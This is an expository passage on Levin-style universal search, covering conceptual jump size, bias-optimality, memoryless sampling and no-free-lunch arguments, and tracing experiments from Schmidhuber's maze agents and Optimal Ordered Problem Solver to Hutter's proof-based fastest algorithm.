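The side-by-side version also needs much more memory, as Solomonoff notes in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*. It has to store the state of every unfinished program, whereas a search in phases can discard each program's work before starting the next.

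### Conceptual jump size

The quantity t/p also measures how hard a problem is for a particular searcher. Solomonoff named it the conceptual jump size:

conceptual jump size = T / P,

where T is the time needed to generate and test a solution and P is the probability that the searcher's prior gives to that solution. Grace Solomonoff quotes his recollection that he had used T/P as a rough estimate of search costs before he met Levin, but had no proof that any search could achieve it.

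If P is 2^(−L), the base-2 logarithm of the jump size is L + log₂ T, the same sum as in Kt. But Kt takes the minimum over all programs that print an answer, while the jump size is calculated for one solution, usually one that a human trainer knows, using the machine's current prior. Apart from the small factor for running in phases, the jump size is an upper limit on the search time. The machine may finish sooner if it finds a faster or more probable solution that the trainer had not thought of.

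Solomonoff gives an example in which a solution takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10^(−16). The jump size is 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. If a better prior halves the number of bits needed to describe the same solution, the solution's probability rises to 10^(−8) and the search takes 100 seconds. A computer a hundred million times faster would shorten the search by the same factor.

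Solomonoff wanted to use the jump size to plan a machine's education. Suppose that a solution is 40 bits away from anything the machine has learned and that each test takes a microsecond. The jump size is then 2^40 microseconds, or nearly 13 days. If the trainer can find three intermediate problems that divide the distance into four steps of 10 bits, and the machine adds each solution to its prior before the next problem, the four searches take about 4 milliseconds in total. In his 1979 notes, Solomonoff hoped for steps of about this size, with 20 bits as a possible maximum. The hard part is finding the intermediate problems, since each needs its own check and a solution that makes the next one shorter to describe. Solomonoff expected that trainers would eventually no longer understand the machine well enough to compute jump sizes. They would then have to judge what it had learned by which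 problems it solved easily, as a teacher does.

### Bias-optimality

Schmidhuber's definition of bias-optimality, published between 2002 and 2004, asks a search to keep within a fixed multiple of the jump size. For a number n ≥ 1, Schmidhuber calls a search n-bias-optimal if, for any total time T, it is sure to solve every problem that has a solution p with

t(p) ≤ P(p) · T / n.

Here t(p) is the time to create, run and test p on the problem, and P(p) is the prior probability of p, which may depend on the problem. If n = 1, the search is bias-optimal in the sense of the first section. The condition is the same as T ≥ n · t(p)/P(p), so an n-bias-optimal search takes at most n times the conceptual jump size of any solution.

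Levin search in phases satisfies this with n = 4. The previous section showed that it finishes in fewer than 4 · 2^L · t steps. The same proof works for any prior whose probabilities sum to at most 1, with 1/P in place of 2^L. So if t ≤ P · T/4, the search finishes before time T. Schmidhuber gives no constant for Levin search and only calls it near-bias-optimal. For his own solver, which reuses answers to earlier tasks, he mentions n = 8 as an acceptable value.

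When running times are known, trying candidates in the ideal order is bias-optimal with n = 1. Suppose the search has just tested a solution with jump size t/p = S. Every candidate tested so far had a t/p of at most S, so testing it took at most S times its probability. The probabilities sum to at most 1, so the whole search took at most S. The ideal order therefore has both the lowest expected search time and the best guarantee for each individual solution.

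A guarantee with n below 1 is impossible if the probabilities sum to 1. For example, four programs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 that take 400, 200, 100 and 100 steps each have a jump size of 800. Together they take 800 steps, so in any schedule the last one finishes after at least 800 steps, and it may be the only one that works.

### Drawing programs at random

A searcher can also draw programs at random from the prior, test each one and forget it. This method is easy to program and needs almost no memory, but it wastes most of the information in the prior. In *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021) study the problem for systems in which a neural network uses examples of inputs and outputs to assign each possible program a probability. They assume that the target program is drawn from this distribution, and they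 count the average number of programs the search tries before it finds the target.

The table gives the average number of tests for several targets and three ways of searching, when program i has probability 2^(−i) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all tests take the same time.

| Target | Probability of the target | In decreasing order of probability | Random draws from the prior | Random draws by square root |
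|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Program 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 32 | 13.7 |
| Program 10 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | 77 |
| Program 20 | about 1 in a million | 20 | about 1 million | about 2,500 |
| Average over all targets | | 2 | infinite | 5.8 |

Suppose program i is the target with prior probability 2^(−i). Trying the programs in order takes i tests to reach program i, so the average number of tests is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …, which equals 2. Drawing programs at random from the prior takes 2^i tests on average to hit program i. Each program then adds 2^(−i) · 2^i = 1 to the overall average, which is therefore infinite.

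This happens with any prior. If a program has probability p, draws from the prior take 1/p tests on average to find it, so it contributes p · 1/p = 1 to the overall average. With 1,000 possible programs, the average is therefore 1,000 tests, the same as if all the programs were drawn with equal probability. Drawing from the prior finds the likely programs sooner than equal draws would, but the delay in finding the unlikely ones exactly cancels the gain.

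The remedy is to draw likely programs less often than the prior suggests. Suppose that we draw program i with probability qᵢ instead. The average number of tests is then the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over all programs. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that this sum is smallest if qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ √pᵢ)² = (Σ √(pᵢ/qᵢ) · √qᵢ)² ≤ (Σ pᵢ/qᵢ) · (Σ qᵢ) = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ.

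So no choice of the qᵢ can bring the average below (Σ √pᵢ)², and the square-root rule reaches this value. In the example, Σ √pᵢ is 1 + √2, so the lowest possible average is about 5.83. The square-root rule draws program 1 with probability 0.29 instead of 0.5, and program 10 about 13 times as often as sampling from the prior would.

If the tests have different known costs cᵢ, then on average each draw costs Σ qᵢ · cᵢ and the search needs Σ pᵢ/qᵢ draws. The expected total cost is the product of the two, and the same inequality shows that it is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ/cᵢ). The best qᵢ again depends on probability divided by cost, but under a square root, because a searcher without memory has to allow for drawing the same failures again.

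A search that tracks which programs it has tried needs fewer tests, but keeping the programs in order takes computation and memory. Fijalkow and colleagues describe priors with a grammar, which builds programs step by step and gives each step a probability. To adapt a grammar for square-root sampling, they take the square root of every step's probability and rescale. In their example, the probability that a program grows by another symbol at each step rises from 0.5 to 0.71. They also devised Heap Search, which lists a grammar's programs in order of decreasing probability, without repeats. On 50 randomly weighted grammars, Heap Search almost always covered more of the total probability in a given time than the other methods tested, including square-root sampling.

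### Infinite averages

The ordered search took only 2 tests on average because the probabilities in the example fall quickly. Under a prior over all programs, probabilities fall much more slowly, and even the best order can take infinitely many tests on average.

To see this, consider programs that print a whole number n. Each consists of a fixed part followed by n in binary, with every digit doubled and the pair 01 at the end, as in the header described in the first section. The second part takes at most 2 · log₂ n + 4 bits, so the program has a weight of at least C/n², where C is a constant that depends on the fixed part. At least i programs thus have a weight of C/i² or more. If we sort all programs by decreasing weight, the one in place i must also have a weight of at least C/i², and it takes i tests to reach. The average number of tests is therefore at least

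C · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which is infinite. The square roots of the weights also have an infinite sum, so by the result of Fijalkow and colleagues every sampler without memory has an infinite average too.

The average search length can be infinite even when most searches are short. Suppose that program i has probability 1/(i · (i + 1)). The ordered search then succeeds at the first test half the time, and it needs more than 999 tests only once in a thousand searches. The average is still infinite because long searches do not become rare fast enough to offset their length.

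Expected time therefore can't be used to compare searches under such a prior, because it is infinite for all of them. The ratio rule still has one advantage when exactly one candidate works. Each time it finishes testing a candidate, no other order could have reached a higher probability of success in the same time. In Black's plot, the curve up to that point is made of the steepest triangles, so no other set of triangles with the same total width could have raised it higher. When running times are unknown, the usual solution is to state a guarantee for each target separately, as Levin and Schmidhuber do. A bound of 4t/p is finite for every program that stops, even if its average over all programs is infinite.

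### Random time limits

A searcher that draws programs from the prior also needs a rule for when to give up on each one, since some never stop. It can draw the time limit at random too. Schmidhuber mentions such methods and says they outperformed traditional ones on toy problems.

Suppose the searcher draws a program from the prior and starts with a limit of 1 step. It tosses a coin and doubles the limit after each heads, stopping at the first tails or when the limit reaches 2^J steps. Each limit is therefore half as likely as the one before it, except the maximum, which has all the remaining probability. The searcher then runs the program up to the limit, checks any output, and starts again with a new draw.

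To work out the expected search time, we need the cost of a draw and its chance of success. The limit is 2^j with probability 2^(−j−1) for each j below J, so each of these J limits adds half a step to the expected cost. The maximum has probability 2^(−J) and adds one step. A draw therefore costs at most J/2 + 1 steps on average. Now take a solution with prior p that needs t steps, where t is at most 2^J. The limit is at least t with a probability of more than 1/(2t), so a draw succeeds with a probability of more than p/(2t). The search needs fewer than 2t/p draws on average, and

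expected time < (J + 2) · t/p.

The bound for Levin search in phases is 4t/p. Here the factor 4 becomes J + 2, where J is the logarithm of the largest limit. If that limit is about a billion steps, J is 30 and the factor is 32. The logarithm arises because short, medium and long limits all get the same share of the time throughout the search, although only limits of about t steps or a little more help much in finding this solution. The search in phases works through the limits from short to long, so the earlier phases together take only about as long as the last.

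If the searcher doesn't know a suitable maximum and lets the coin choose the limit without one, every possible limit still adds half a step, so the expected number of steps in a single draw is infinite. A typical search still takes only about (t/p) · log₂(t/p) steps, because a limit far above t/p steps rarely comes up within the roughly t/p draws it needs. The logarithmic factor makes the search slower, but the searcher needs no memory, and thousands of computers can work on the same problem without communicating. Random draws can even be much faster than the search in phases if many long programs solve the problem, because their probabilities add up.

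### What the prior assumes

All these results take the prior as given, and a prior can be uninformative. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidates works, and each is equally likely to be the one. Every order then takes 500.5 tests on average. Changing the order during the search does not help, because each failure leaves the remaining candidates equally likely.

The same is true on average over all possible problems. For a fixed set of 1,000 candidates, a problem is a table that shows which of them pass the check, and there are 2^1000 such tables. If all tables are equally likely, each untested candidate passes with probability 1/2, whatever the earlier tests have shown, so it doesn't matter which one is tested next. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems, and people often cite them against the idea of a general-purpose search or learning method.

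The theorem is about the number of tests, not the time they take. If the candidates are equally likely but some run faster than others, the ratio rule puts the fast ones first, which shortens the average search time. The theorem also requires a finite list, because no uniform distribution over infinitely many programs exists. If all of them had the same probability, the sum would be either zero or infinite, so any prior over all programs has to favour some of them.

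Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter object to the uniform distribution. Their 2011 paper is about learning from examples, where a similar theorem implies that no method predicts unseen cases better than chance. They reply that treating all problems as equally likely is a strong and implausible assumption. Nearly all of the 2^1000 tables are noise. There are fewer than 2^980 programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one table in a million has a program that short. Assuming a uniform distribution therefore means expecting practically every new problem to have no pattern, and problems in science and engineering are not like that. Lattimore and Hutter prefer Solomonoff's prior, which gives some probability to every computable pattern and more to patterns with short programs.

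Their reply is convincing against the uniform distribution, but it does not prove that the problems people care about have short solutions. A searcher that divides its time by program length assumes that they do. On problems without any pattern, this assumption slows the search relatively little. Universal search takes at most a constant factor longer than testing the candidates one by one, which on average needs as few tests as any other method. The slowdown can be much larger if a simple solution happens to need a long program on the searcher's machine.

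## 1995 to 2004: searching for programs that control an agent

How long a program must be depends on the instructions it can use. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, ran Levin search on ordinary computers, using small sets of instructions suited to particular tasks.

An early application was to neural networks, which compute outputs from inputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Most training methods adjust the weights directly. In *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, Schmidhuber (1995) instead searched for short programs that generate a solution, such as a set of weights, in the hope that simple networks would do better on unseen cases. A longer article, *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, followed in 1997, and Piepenbrock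 and Brugman (2020) published code that reproduces its experiments.

An agent in a maze often needs to remember what it did before, unlike a network that processes each input separately.

### A maze with 952 squares

Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, applied Levin search to mazes in which the agent cannot see where it is. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) give a fuller account in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. Their large maze is a grid of 39 by 38 squares, 952 of them free, and the shortest path from start to goal takes 127 steps. The agent can find out only whether the way ahead is blocked and whether each of the squares to its left and right is free, so many places in the maze look the same to it. A program can still tell them apart, because its current line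 and its loop counters act as a memory.

Programs in the search could use nine instructions. Eight tell the agent to walk forward until a condition holds (a wall ahead, an opening on the left or an opening on the right) and then turn left, turn right or, at an opening, keep its direction. The ninth jumps to another line of the program and repeats one to five times, or forever. The agent returns to the start before each test, and the program ends if the agent hits a wall.

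Levin search found this program:

1. Walk forward until there is an opening on the left.
2. Jump to line 1, three times.
3. Walk forward until there is an opening on the left, then turn left.
4. Jump to line 1, five times.

Lines 1 and 2 take the agent past four openings, and line 3 makes it turn at the fifth. Line 4 repeats this until the agent has done it six times, which brings it to the goal along a shortest path. The search took 97,395,311 steps, counting every forward step and turn of every program it tested.

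Schmidhuber and colleagues compared this with random search and with Q-learning, a standard method that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

| Method | Information available | Steps until the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The agent's exact situation (952 possible inputs) | 694,933 on average |
| Q-learning | Which of the four neighbouring squares are free (16 inputs) | More than 1 billion |
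| Q-learning | The last five instructions (37,449 inputs) | More than 1 billion |
| Random search | The conditions built into the instructions | More than 1 billion |
| Levin search | The conditions built into the instructions | 97,395,311 |

When the agent knows where it is, Q-learning is about 140 times faster than Levin search. Levin search is attractive only when that information is missing. Even then the comparison is not quite fair, because only Levin search could use the jump instruction. The other methods had no time limit per attempt, so a jump could have trapped them in an endless loop. Without jumps, the successful path takes about 30 instructions, and random search would draw that exact sequence about once in 8³⁰ (roughly 10²⁷) attempts. The experiment shows that loops help a great deal, but it does not separate their effect from that of the search method.

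### Comparing the cost with the theory

The program's prior is easy to work out. Each of the four instructions has a probability of 1/9. Each of the two jumps also needs a target, which is one of four lines, and one of six settings for the number of repeats. The prior is therefore

(1/9)⁴ · (1/4 · 1/6)² = 1/3,779,136 ≈ 2.65 × 10⁻⁷,

which corresponds to a length of about 22 bits.

Each phase in this version has a value F, which starts at 1 and doubles from one phase to the next. A program with prior p takes part in a phase only if p is at least 1/F, and it may then run for 200 · p · F steps. The program above first qualifies when F is 2²², about 4.2 million. It may then run for about 222 steps, enough for the 127-step path. If the priors of the programs in this phase summed to 1 and each program used its whole allowance, the phase would take 200 · 2²² steps, about 839 million. The actual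 search, including all earlier phases, took less than an eighth of that.

One reason is that the search seems not to have rerun programs that had already failed. The published procedure tests only programs "not yet executed". In phase 2²², the only new programs are those with four lines, exactly two of which are jumps. There are 221,184 of them, with a combined prior of about 0.06, so they can use at most 49 million steps. About 975,000 programs qualified in earlier phases, and their allowances come to 276 million steps. The other reason is that most programs stopped early, many presumably because the agent walked into a wall. On average they ran for only 80 to 100 steps.

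Taken literally, the rule gives every program a single run of between 200 and 400 steps, so the search would never find a solution that needs 1,000 steps and would lose Levin's guarantee. The rule may mean only that no program runs twice within the same phase. Then the guarantee holds, and the average run must have been even shorter.

The choice of instructions mattered more than any of this. "Walk forward until there is an opening on the left" covers a corridor of any length and stops where the agent may have to choose a direction. A search that chose between going forward, turning left and turning right at each of 127 steps would have about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. The walking instructions reduce the path to about 30 choices, and the jumps reduce these to a four-line program. The maze also suits the instructions unusually well, since the shortest path turns left at every fifth opening.

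If the search had to build each of the two walking instructions from four simpler ones, the program would contain six more choices among nine instructions. The search would then take roughly 9⁶, or half a million, times as long, which is about 50 trillion steps. Schmidhuber and colleagues call the nine instructions the initial bias provided by the programmer, and they point out that the language is not universal. Programs written in it can't solve mazes in which the agent has to turn round in a corridor. They obtained similar results in many other mazes, but short programs could solve those too.

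### Changing the prior after each success

Plain Levin search starts every new task with the same prior, even if it has just solved a similar one. Wiering and Schmidhuber's adaptive Levin search changes the prior after each success. It stores a probability for each instruction on each line of the program. When a program succeeds, the probability of each instruction it used rises from p to p + γ(1 − p), and the probability of every other instruction on that line falls from p to (1 − γ)p. The learning rate γ is between 0 and 1.

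For example, if γ is 0.32 and all nine instructions start with a probability of 1/9, one success raises the probability of the successful program's instruction on each line to about 0.40. If that program has four lines and no jumps, it becomes about 160 times as likely as before, so the search would find it much sooner the next time. A four-line program that differs from it on every line becomes about five times less likely. The table records only which instruction stood on which line. If the next task needs the same program with one extra instruction at the beginning, every old instruction moves down a line and most of the benefit is lost.

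An update can therefore make the next search slower. The success-story algorithm tries to detect such updates and undo them. Before each update, it saves the current probabilities, the time and the total reward so far. At each checkpoint, it compares the reward per step since the latest update with the reward per step since the update before it. If the more recent rate is not higher, the algorithm restores the probabilities saved before the latest update and repeats the comparison with the updates that remain.

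Suppose the learner has made changes after 1,000 and 2,000 steps, when its total reward was 5 and 15. After 4,000 steps the total is 25. Since the second change it has earned 10 in 2,000 steps, or 0.005 per step. Since the first change it has earned 20 in 3,000 steps, or about 0.0067 per step. The algorithm undoes the second change because 0.005 is lower than 0.0067. It keeps the first because 0.0067 is higher than the average of 0.00625 over all 4,000 steps.

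In general, let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the changes that survive. After each checkpoint,

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Time spent searching counts in t, so a change that slows the search lowers the rate. However, the inequalities don't prove that the surviving changes caused the improvement. The learner has only one history to judge by, so a useless change survives if easier tasks happen to follow it. The algorithm may also undo useful changes if the tasks get harder too quickly. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes little sense where rewards keep falling whatever the learner does.

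They tested both methods in a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals, each further from the start than the last. The learner first had to find goals 1 to 4 in order ten times, then goals 1 to 5 ten times, and so on up to goals 1 to 7. The table shows how many thousand steps it needed for the first round with each set of goals.

| Search | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
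| Plain Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, prior reset for each set | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| The same with the success-story algorithm | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| Adaptive, prior kept between sets | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| The same with the success-story algorithm | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps for all seven goals, and the adaptive versions needed between 0.23 and 0.65 million. The cleanest comparison is with the versions that reset the prior, because they began the set without any experience. Of these, the one with the success-story algorithm needed 405,000 steps, about 69 times fewer than plain search. It gained this much because the goals came in order of difficulty, so each solution made the next one more likely. The lower figures for versions that kept the prior leave out the steps used in earlier training, but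 the best learner used only 873,000 steps for all 40 rounds.

Experience did not always help. On goals 1 to 5, the learners that kept their prior did worse than those that reset it. After ten rounds with the first four goals, their prior favoured the old solutions too strongly.

Goals 5 and 6 show how the success-story algorithm can correct this. The simplest program for goal 5 ends with a walking instruction, and the best program for goal 6 is the same except that it ends with a jump. Finding goal 5 therefore makes a jump on the last line less likely, which delays the search for goal 6. When too much time passes without a reward, the algorithm undoes the change and the jump becomes more likely again. With a kept prior, the algorithm reduced the search on goals 1 to 6 from 192,000 steps to 85,000.

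All the adaptive results are for the best of 95 learning rates, and the table omits the steps spent finding that rate. High learning rates often failed when the learner kept its prior without using the success-story algorithm, but every rate worked within 100 million steps when the algorithm was added. This makes the method more robust, but 100 million steps is still more than the 39 million plain search needed for all four sets together.

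A program can also change the prior itself. In another experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues added an instruction that raises the probability of another instruction by 15 per cent. The learner had to compute x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. It learned the last function after about 100 million trials, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. It made some 500,000 changes to its own probabilities and kept about 200 of them. Here too, the experimenters had arranged the tasks so that each one prepared the learner for the next.

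### Keeping old programs

The success-story algorithm undoes a harmful change only after the search has lost time because of it. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, published in versions between 2002 and 2004, avoids this problem by storing successful programs instead of changing the prior after each success. It freezes each stored program so that later programs can't overwrite it, but they can call it or edit a copy of it.

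Freezing a program does not make any other program less likely, because a call to it has the same probability before and after it is frozen. For example, if only four programs are frozen, a new program that tries to call a fifth stops with an error. If the search later freezes a fifth program, the same call works. As the collection grows, however, programs must be longer to specify which old program to use and which part of it to change.

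For each new task, the solver divides its time into two halves:

- **Extensions of the latest successful program.** The solver tests these only on the new task. An extension behaves exactly like the old program on the earlier tasks, because the old program finishes those without ever reading the added instructions.
- **Fresh programs.** If the aim is one program for all tasks, the solver has to test each fresh program on every task so far, so these tests become more expensive as the tasks accumulate.

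Within each half, the solver builds programs one instruction at a time and runs them as it builds them. When a program reaches its end and needs another instruction, the solver tries each possible continuation in turn. If two programs both begin with instructions A and B, but one continues with C and the other with D, the solver runs A and B once, tries C, undoes everything that C changed, and then tries D. To do this, it records the old content of every memory cell that a program changes. It abandons any program that makes an error or uses more than its share of time. This backtracking saves memory and avoids repeated work, and undoing changes takes about as long as making them.

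Schmidhuber concludes that the solver is 8-bias-optimal, meaning that if a program with probability P solves the current tasks in k steps, the solver needs at most 8k/P steps, apart from overheads that depend on the hardware. He multiplies three factors of 2, for dividing the time into halves, doubling the time limit in each phase, and undoing changes. But doubling the time limit can increase the search time by up to a factor of 4, as the proof for Levin search in phases showed, so a strict count gives 16 instead of 8. The difference matters little in practice, since Schmidhuber expects hardware overheads to raise the factor anyway, though to less than 100.

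The guarantee depends on the programs frozen so far. If a short new program can reuse an old one, P can be large, which makes the search fast. If the old programs are useless for the new task, P is as small as it was at the start, and the guarantee does not help. Schmidhuber wrote in 2002 that his solver was, "in a quite pragmatic sense", the fastest general way to solve one task after another. In the 2004 version, he more cautiously called the method time-optimal in a certain sense.

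### The Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested the solver on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a program that solves the puzzle can be short. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it.

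In the first attempt, the solver had not got beyond three disks after a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then had it start with 30 easier tasks: writing n ones followed by n twos, for n from 1 to 30. These tasks can also be solved by a short program that calls itself.

The solver, which now had 73 instructions, found clumsy programs for n up to 5 within about an hour. After roughly 0.3 days it found a short program that worked for every n. It then solved the puzzle for one disk almost at once and for two disks after more than a day. About three days into the run, while working on three disks, it found a program that works for any number of disks. The whole run, up to 30 disks, took four days and about 679 billion steps. The 30-disk puzzle alone took 33 billion steps because its solution is so long.

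The successful program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the frozen program for ones and twos, and the other seven solve the puzzle. Schmidhuber estimates that this reuse made the search about 1,000 times faster, cutting the time from several years to a few days.

He deserves part of the credit, because before the puzzle began he had raised the probabilities of six useful instructions by hand, including the instruction for raising probabilities. The table gives the priors with and without his changes. He reports three of the values. The fourth, for reuse without his changes, follows from the same arithmetic.

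| | Seven instructions that solve the puzzle directly | Ten instructions that first reuse the old program |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions equally likely at the start | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Six instructions made more likely by hand | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Schmidhuber's changes to the initial probabilities made the program that reuses the old solution about 2,000 times more likely than the direct program. Without them, it would have been much less likely than the direct program, and the earlier training would not have helped in this way. The experiment shows that the solver can use an old solution to speed up a new search, but Schmidhuber had to supply both a suitable easier task and suitable initial probabilities.

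A better choice of instructions would have helped even more. Schmidhuber calculates that in a language of only seven instructions, including those the solution needs, the direct program would have had a prior of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ without any training on easier tasks. That is about 13,000 times the prior of the program that the solver found.

He also compares the result with ordinary planning programs, which tended to fail beyond 15 disks. The planners search through sequences of moves, whereas his solver searches through programs that produce them. Searching through programs is an advantage when a puzzle's solution is very long but regular. But the planners had no easier tasks to learn from and used only the instructions that the puzzle requires, so the comparison does not show which is better in general.

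Some limits of the solver matter especially for agents. It does not invent easier tasks, and solving a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone. To backtrack, it must also be able to return the environment to an earlier state. This is easy in a simulated maze, but a real robot cannot undo some of its actions, such as breaking a vase.

A policy that has worked so far may also stop working. Schmidhuber's example is a choice between two boxes. On the nth trial, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2ⁿ. The left box contains more on each of the first nine trials, so a search for the policy with the best results so far will favor the left box. On the tenth trial, it contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024. To choose correctly, the agent has to notice the pattern and predict what comes next. Schmidhuber proposed using one copy of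 his solver to find programs that predict the environment and another to find good actions according to those predictions. He left open whether this would be a near-optimal use of computing time.

### Smaller languages and other schedules

Because so much depends on the instructions, Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, recommend designing a language for each type of problem. Promising programs get short codes, and the language can leave out everything irrelevant. This gives the search a smaller constant factor, but it can find fewer solutions. In the extreme case, the language contains a single program and no search is needed. As a safeguard, a user can keep a universal language as a fallback by giving its programs longer codes. Then, even if the special instructions prove useless, the search is slower than plain Levin search by only a constant factor.

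The "programs" can be copies of the same algorithm. Many algorithms make random choices, and their running time can vary greatly with the random seed, the number that determines those choices. Schaul and Schmidhuber treat each seed as a program and give half the running time to the first seed, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. Suppose that the algorithm takes 1 second with half the seeds and 1,024 seconds with the rest. A single run takes 512.5 seconds on average, but by their formula the search through seeds takes 12. Restarting the algorithm with a new seed after every second would take only 2 seconds on average, but unlike the search through seeds, it requires knowing about the fast runs in advance.

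They tested the idea on 100 logical formulas with 250 variables, half of which were unsatisfiable. One algorithm was fast on satisfiable formulas but never halted on the others. A second algorithm handled both kinds but was slower. The search gave a third of its time to the second algorithm, a third to the first seed of the fast one, and a third to all its other seeds. It was therefore never more than three times slower than the better of the two algorithms with its first seed. Unlike plain universal search, it halts on unsatisfiable formulas, because the second algorithm can prove that no solution exists.

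One can also keep the language and change the order of the search. In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues number the programs and let the user assign a weight to each step of each program. The search always runs the available step with the lowest weight. If the t-th step of program i has weight 2ⁱ · t, the result is Chen and Flum's halving schedule. If the weight is i · t instead, the search needs at most about i · t · log₂(i · t) steps to reach that step. For the millionth program and a running time of 1,000 steps, this is about 30 billion steps, compared with something like 2^1,000,000 under the halving schedule. However, the slowdown now grows with the logarithm of the running time instead of staying constant.

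Other costs suit other purposes. Someone who wants to compress data may care more about a program's length than its speed, while someone who will run the program every day may prefer a longer one that is faster. But the cost has to make the search return to every program repeatedly. With a cost of t − 1/i, for example, the first step of every program has a lower cost than the second step of any program. Because there are infinitely many programs, the search would never run any of them for a second step.

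## 2000 to 2005: using proofs to reduce the search constant

Levin search needs a reasonably fast way to check solutions, and the search constant applies again to every new input. Marcus Hutter, who was also at IDSIA, avoided both problems by searching for proofs about programs. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2000) presented a first version of his algorithm, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) gave the full analysis.

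The algorithm works for any problem with an exact formal description, even if nobody knows a fast way to check the answers. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The usual method takes slightly fewer than 2n³ additions and multiplications, and Volker Strassen found one that takes a constant times n^2.81. But as far as Hutter knew, verifying a product takes about as long as computing it, and Levin search might have to verify a huge number of wrong ones. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a logical formula is satisfiable, don't suit Levin search either, because a bare "no" includes nothing that can be checked.

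### Proofs, time bounds and one program to run

The user supplies the problem as p\*, which can be a slow program or just a formal description of the right answers. The algorithm then runs three processes side by side:

1. Process A gets 10 per cent of the time and looks for proofs. It goes through all strings in order of length and picks out the valid proofs in a fixed system of logic. Some of these prove that a program p gives the same output as p\* on every input x and needs at most t(x) steps. A puts each such program on a list, together with its time bound t.
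2. Process B also gets 10 per cent. It computes each time bound on the list for the input at hand. For example, if t(x) is 2n³ and the matrices have 1,000 rows, the bound is 2 billion steps. A time bound is itself a small program and may be slow, so B divides its time as Levin search does, with shares that halve for every extra bit of p and t.
3. Process C gets 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step. Then it starts afresh with whichever program now has the lowest bound and runs it for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. Until B has found a bound, C runs p\* itself. It prints the output of the first program that finishes.

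C never has to check an output, because a proof has already shown that the program is right on every input. Apart from p\*, a program without such a proof never runs, even if it is fast and correct. The proof must also cover the time bound, because a correct program can be far too slow, and without a proven bound C could detect this only by running it. With proven bounds, C can compare programs in advance and run only the best one.

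Suppose that C is partway through a run of 256 steps when B finds a program with a bound of 1,000 steps. C finishes the run, then runs the new program for 512 steps, which may be too few, and then for 1,024, which must be enough. By then C has used at most 2,047 steps. Since C gets 80 per cent of the time, the whole algorithm has used at most about 2,559.

### The running time, term by term

Let p be any program with a proof of this kind, let t(x) be its proven time bound, and let s(x) be the number of steps it takes to compute that bound. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

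5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on the input. If the proof has m bits, then

d = 40 · 2^(length of p + length of t),

c ≈ 40 · 2^(m+1) · m²,

leaving out a constant in c that depends on the system of logic.

The factor 5 comes from process C. Its runs double in length, which multiplies the time by up to 4, as in Levin search in phases. C gets only 80% of the time, so the factor becomes 4/0.8 = 5. Hutter could reduce this only to slightly more than 4, by giving C a larger share of the time, but that makes d and c larger. Schmidhuber reports that Hutter later told him any factor above 1 is possible.

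The constant c accounts for the time spent finding the proof. Fewer than 2^(m+1) strings have at most m bits, and checking each takes about m² steps. Process A gets a tenth of the time, which gives a factor of 10. Another factor of 4 arises because C may have just started a long run of a slower program when the right bound becomes available. C finishes that run and then starts a run twice as long, by the end of which up to four times as much time may have passed. The term d · s(x) accounts for the time spent computing the time bound on the particular input, with the same factors of 10 and 4.

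For example, suppose that p has 100 bits, its time bound has 50 and the proof has 1,000.

| Term | What it pays for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 · t(x) | Running p | 5 times the proven bound |
| d · s(x) | Computing the time bound for this input | About 6 × 10^46 times s(x) |
| c | Finding the proof | About 10^309 steps |

If the problem had a quick check, Levin search would take up to 4 · 2^100, or about 5 × 10^30, times as long as p. In Hutter's algorithm, the factor on p's running time is only 5. The exponential factor moves to the search for the proof, where it is even larger because a proof about p has to mention p and is therefore longer than p. But this search does not depend on the input, so a user who keeps the list has to do it only once.

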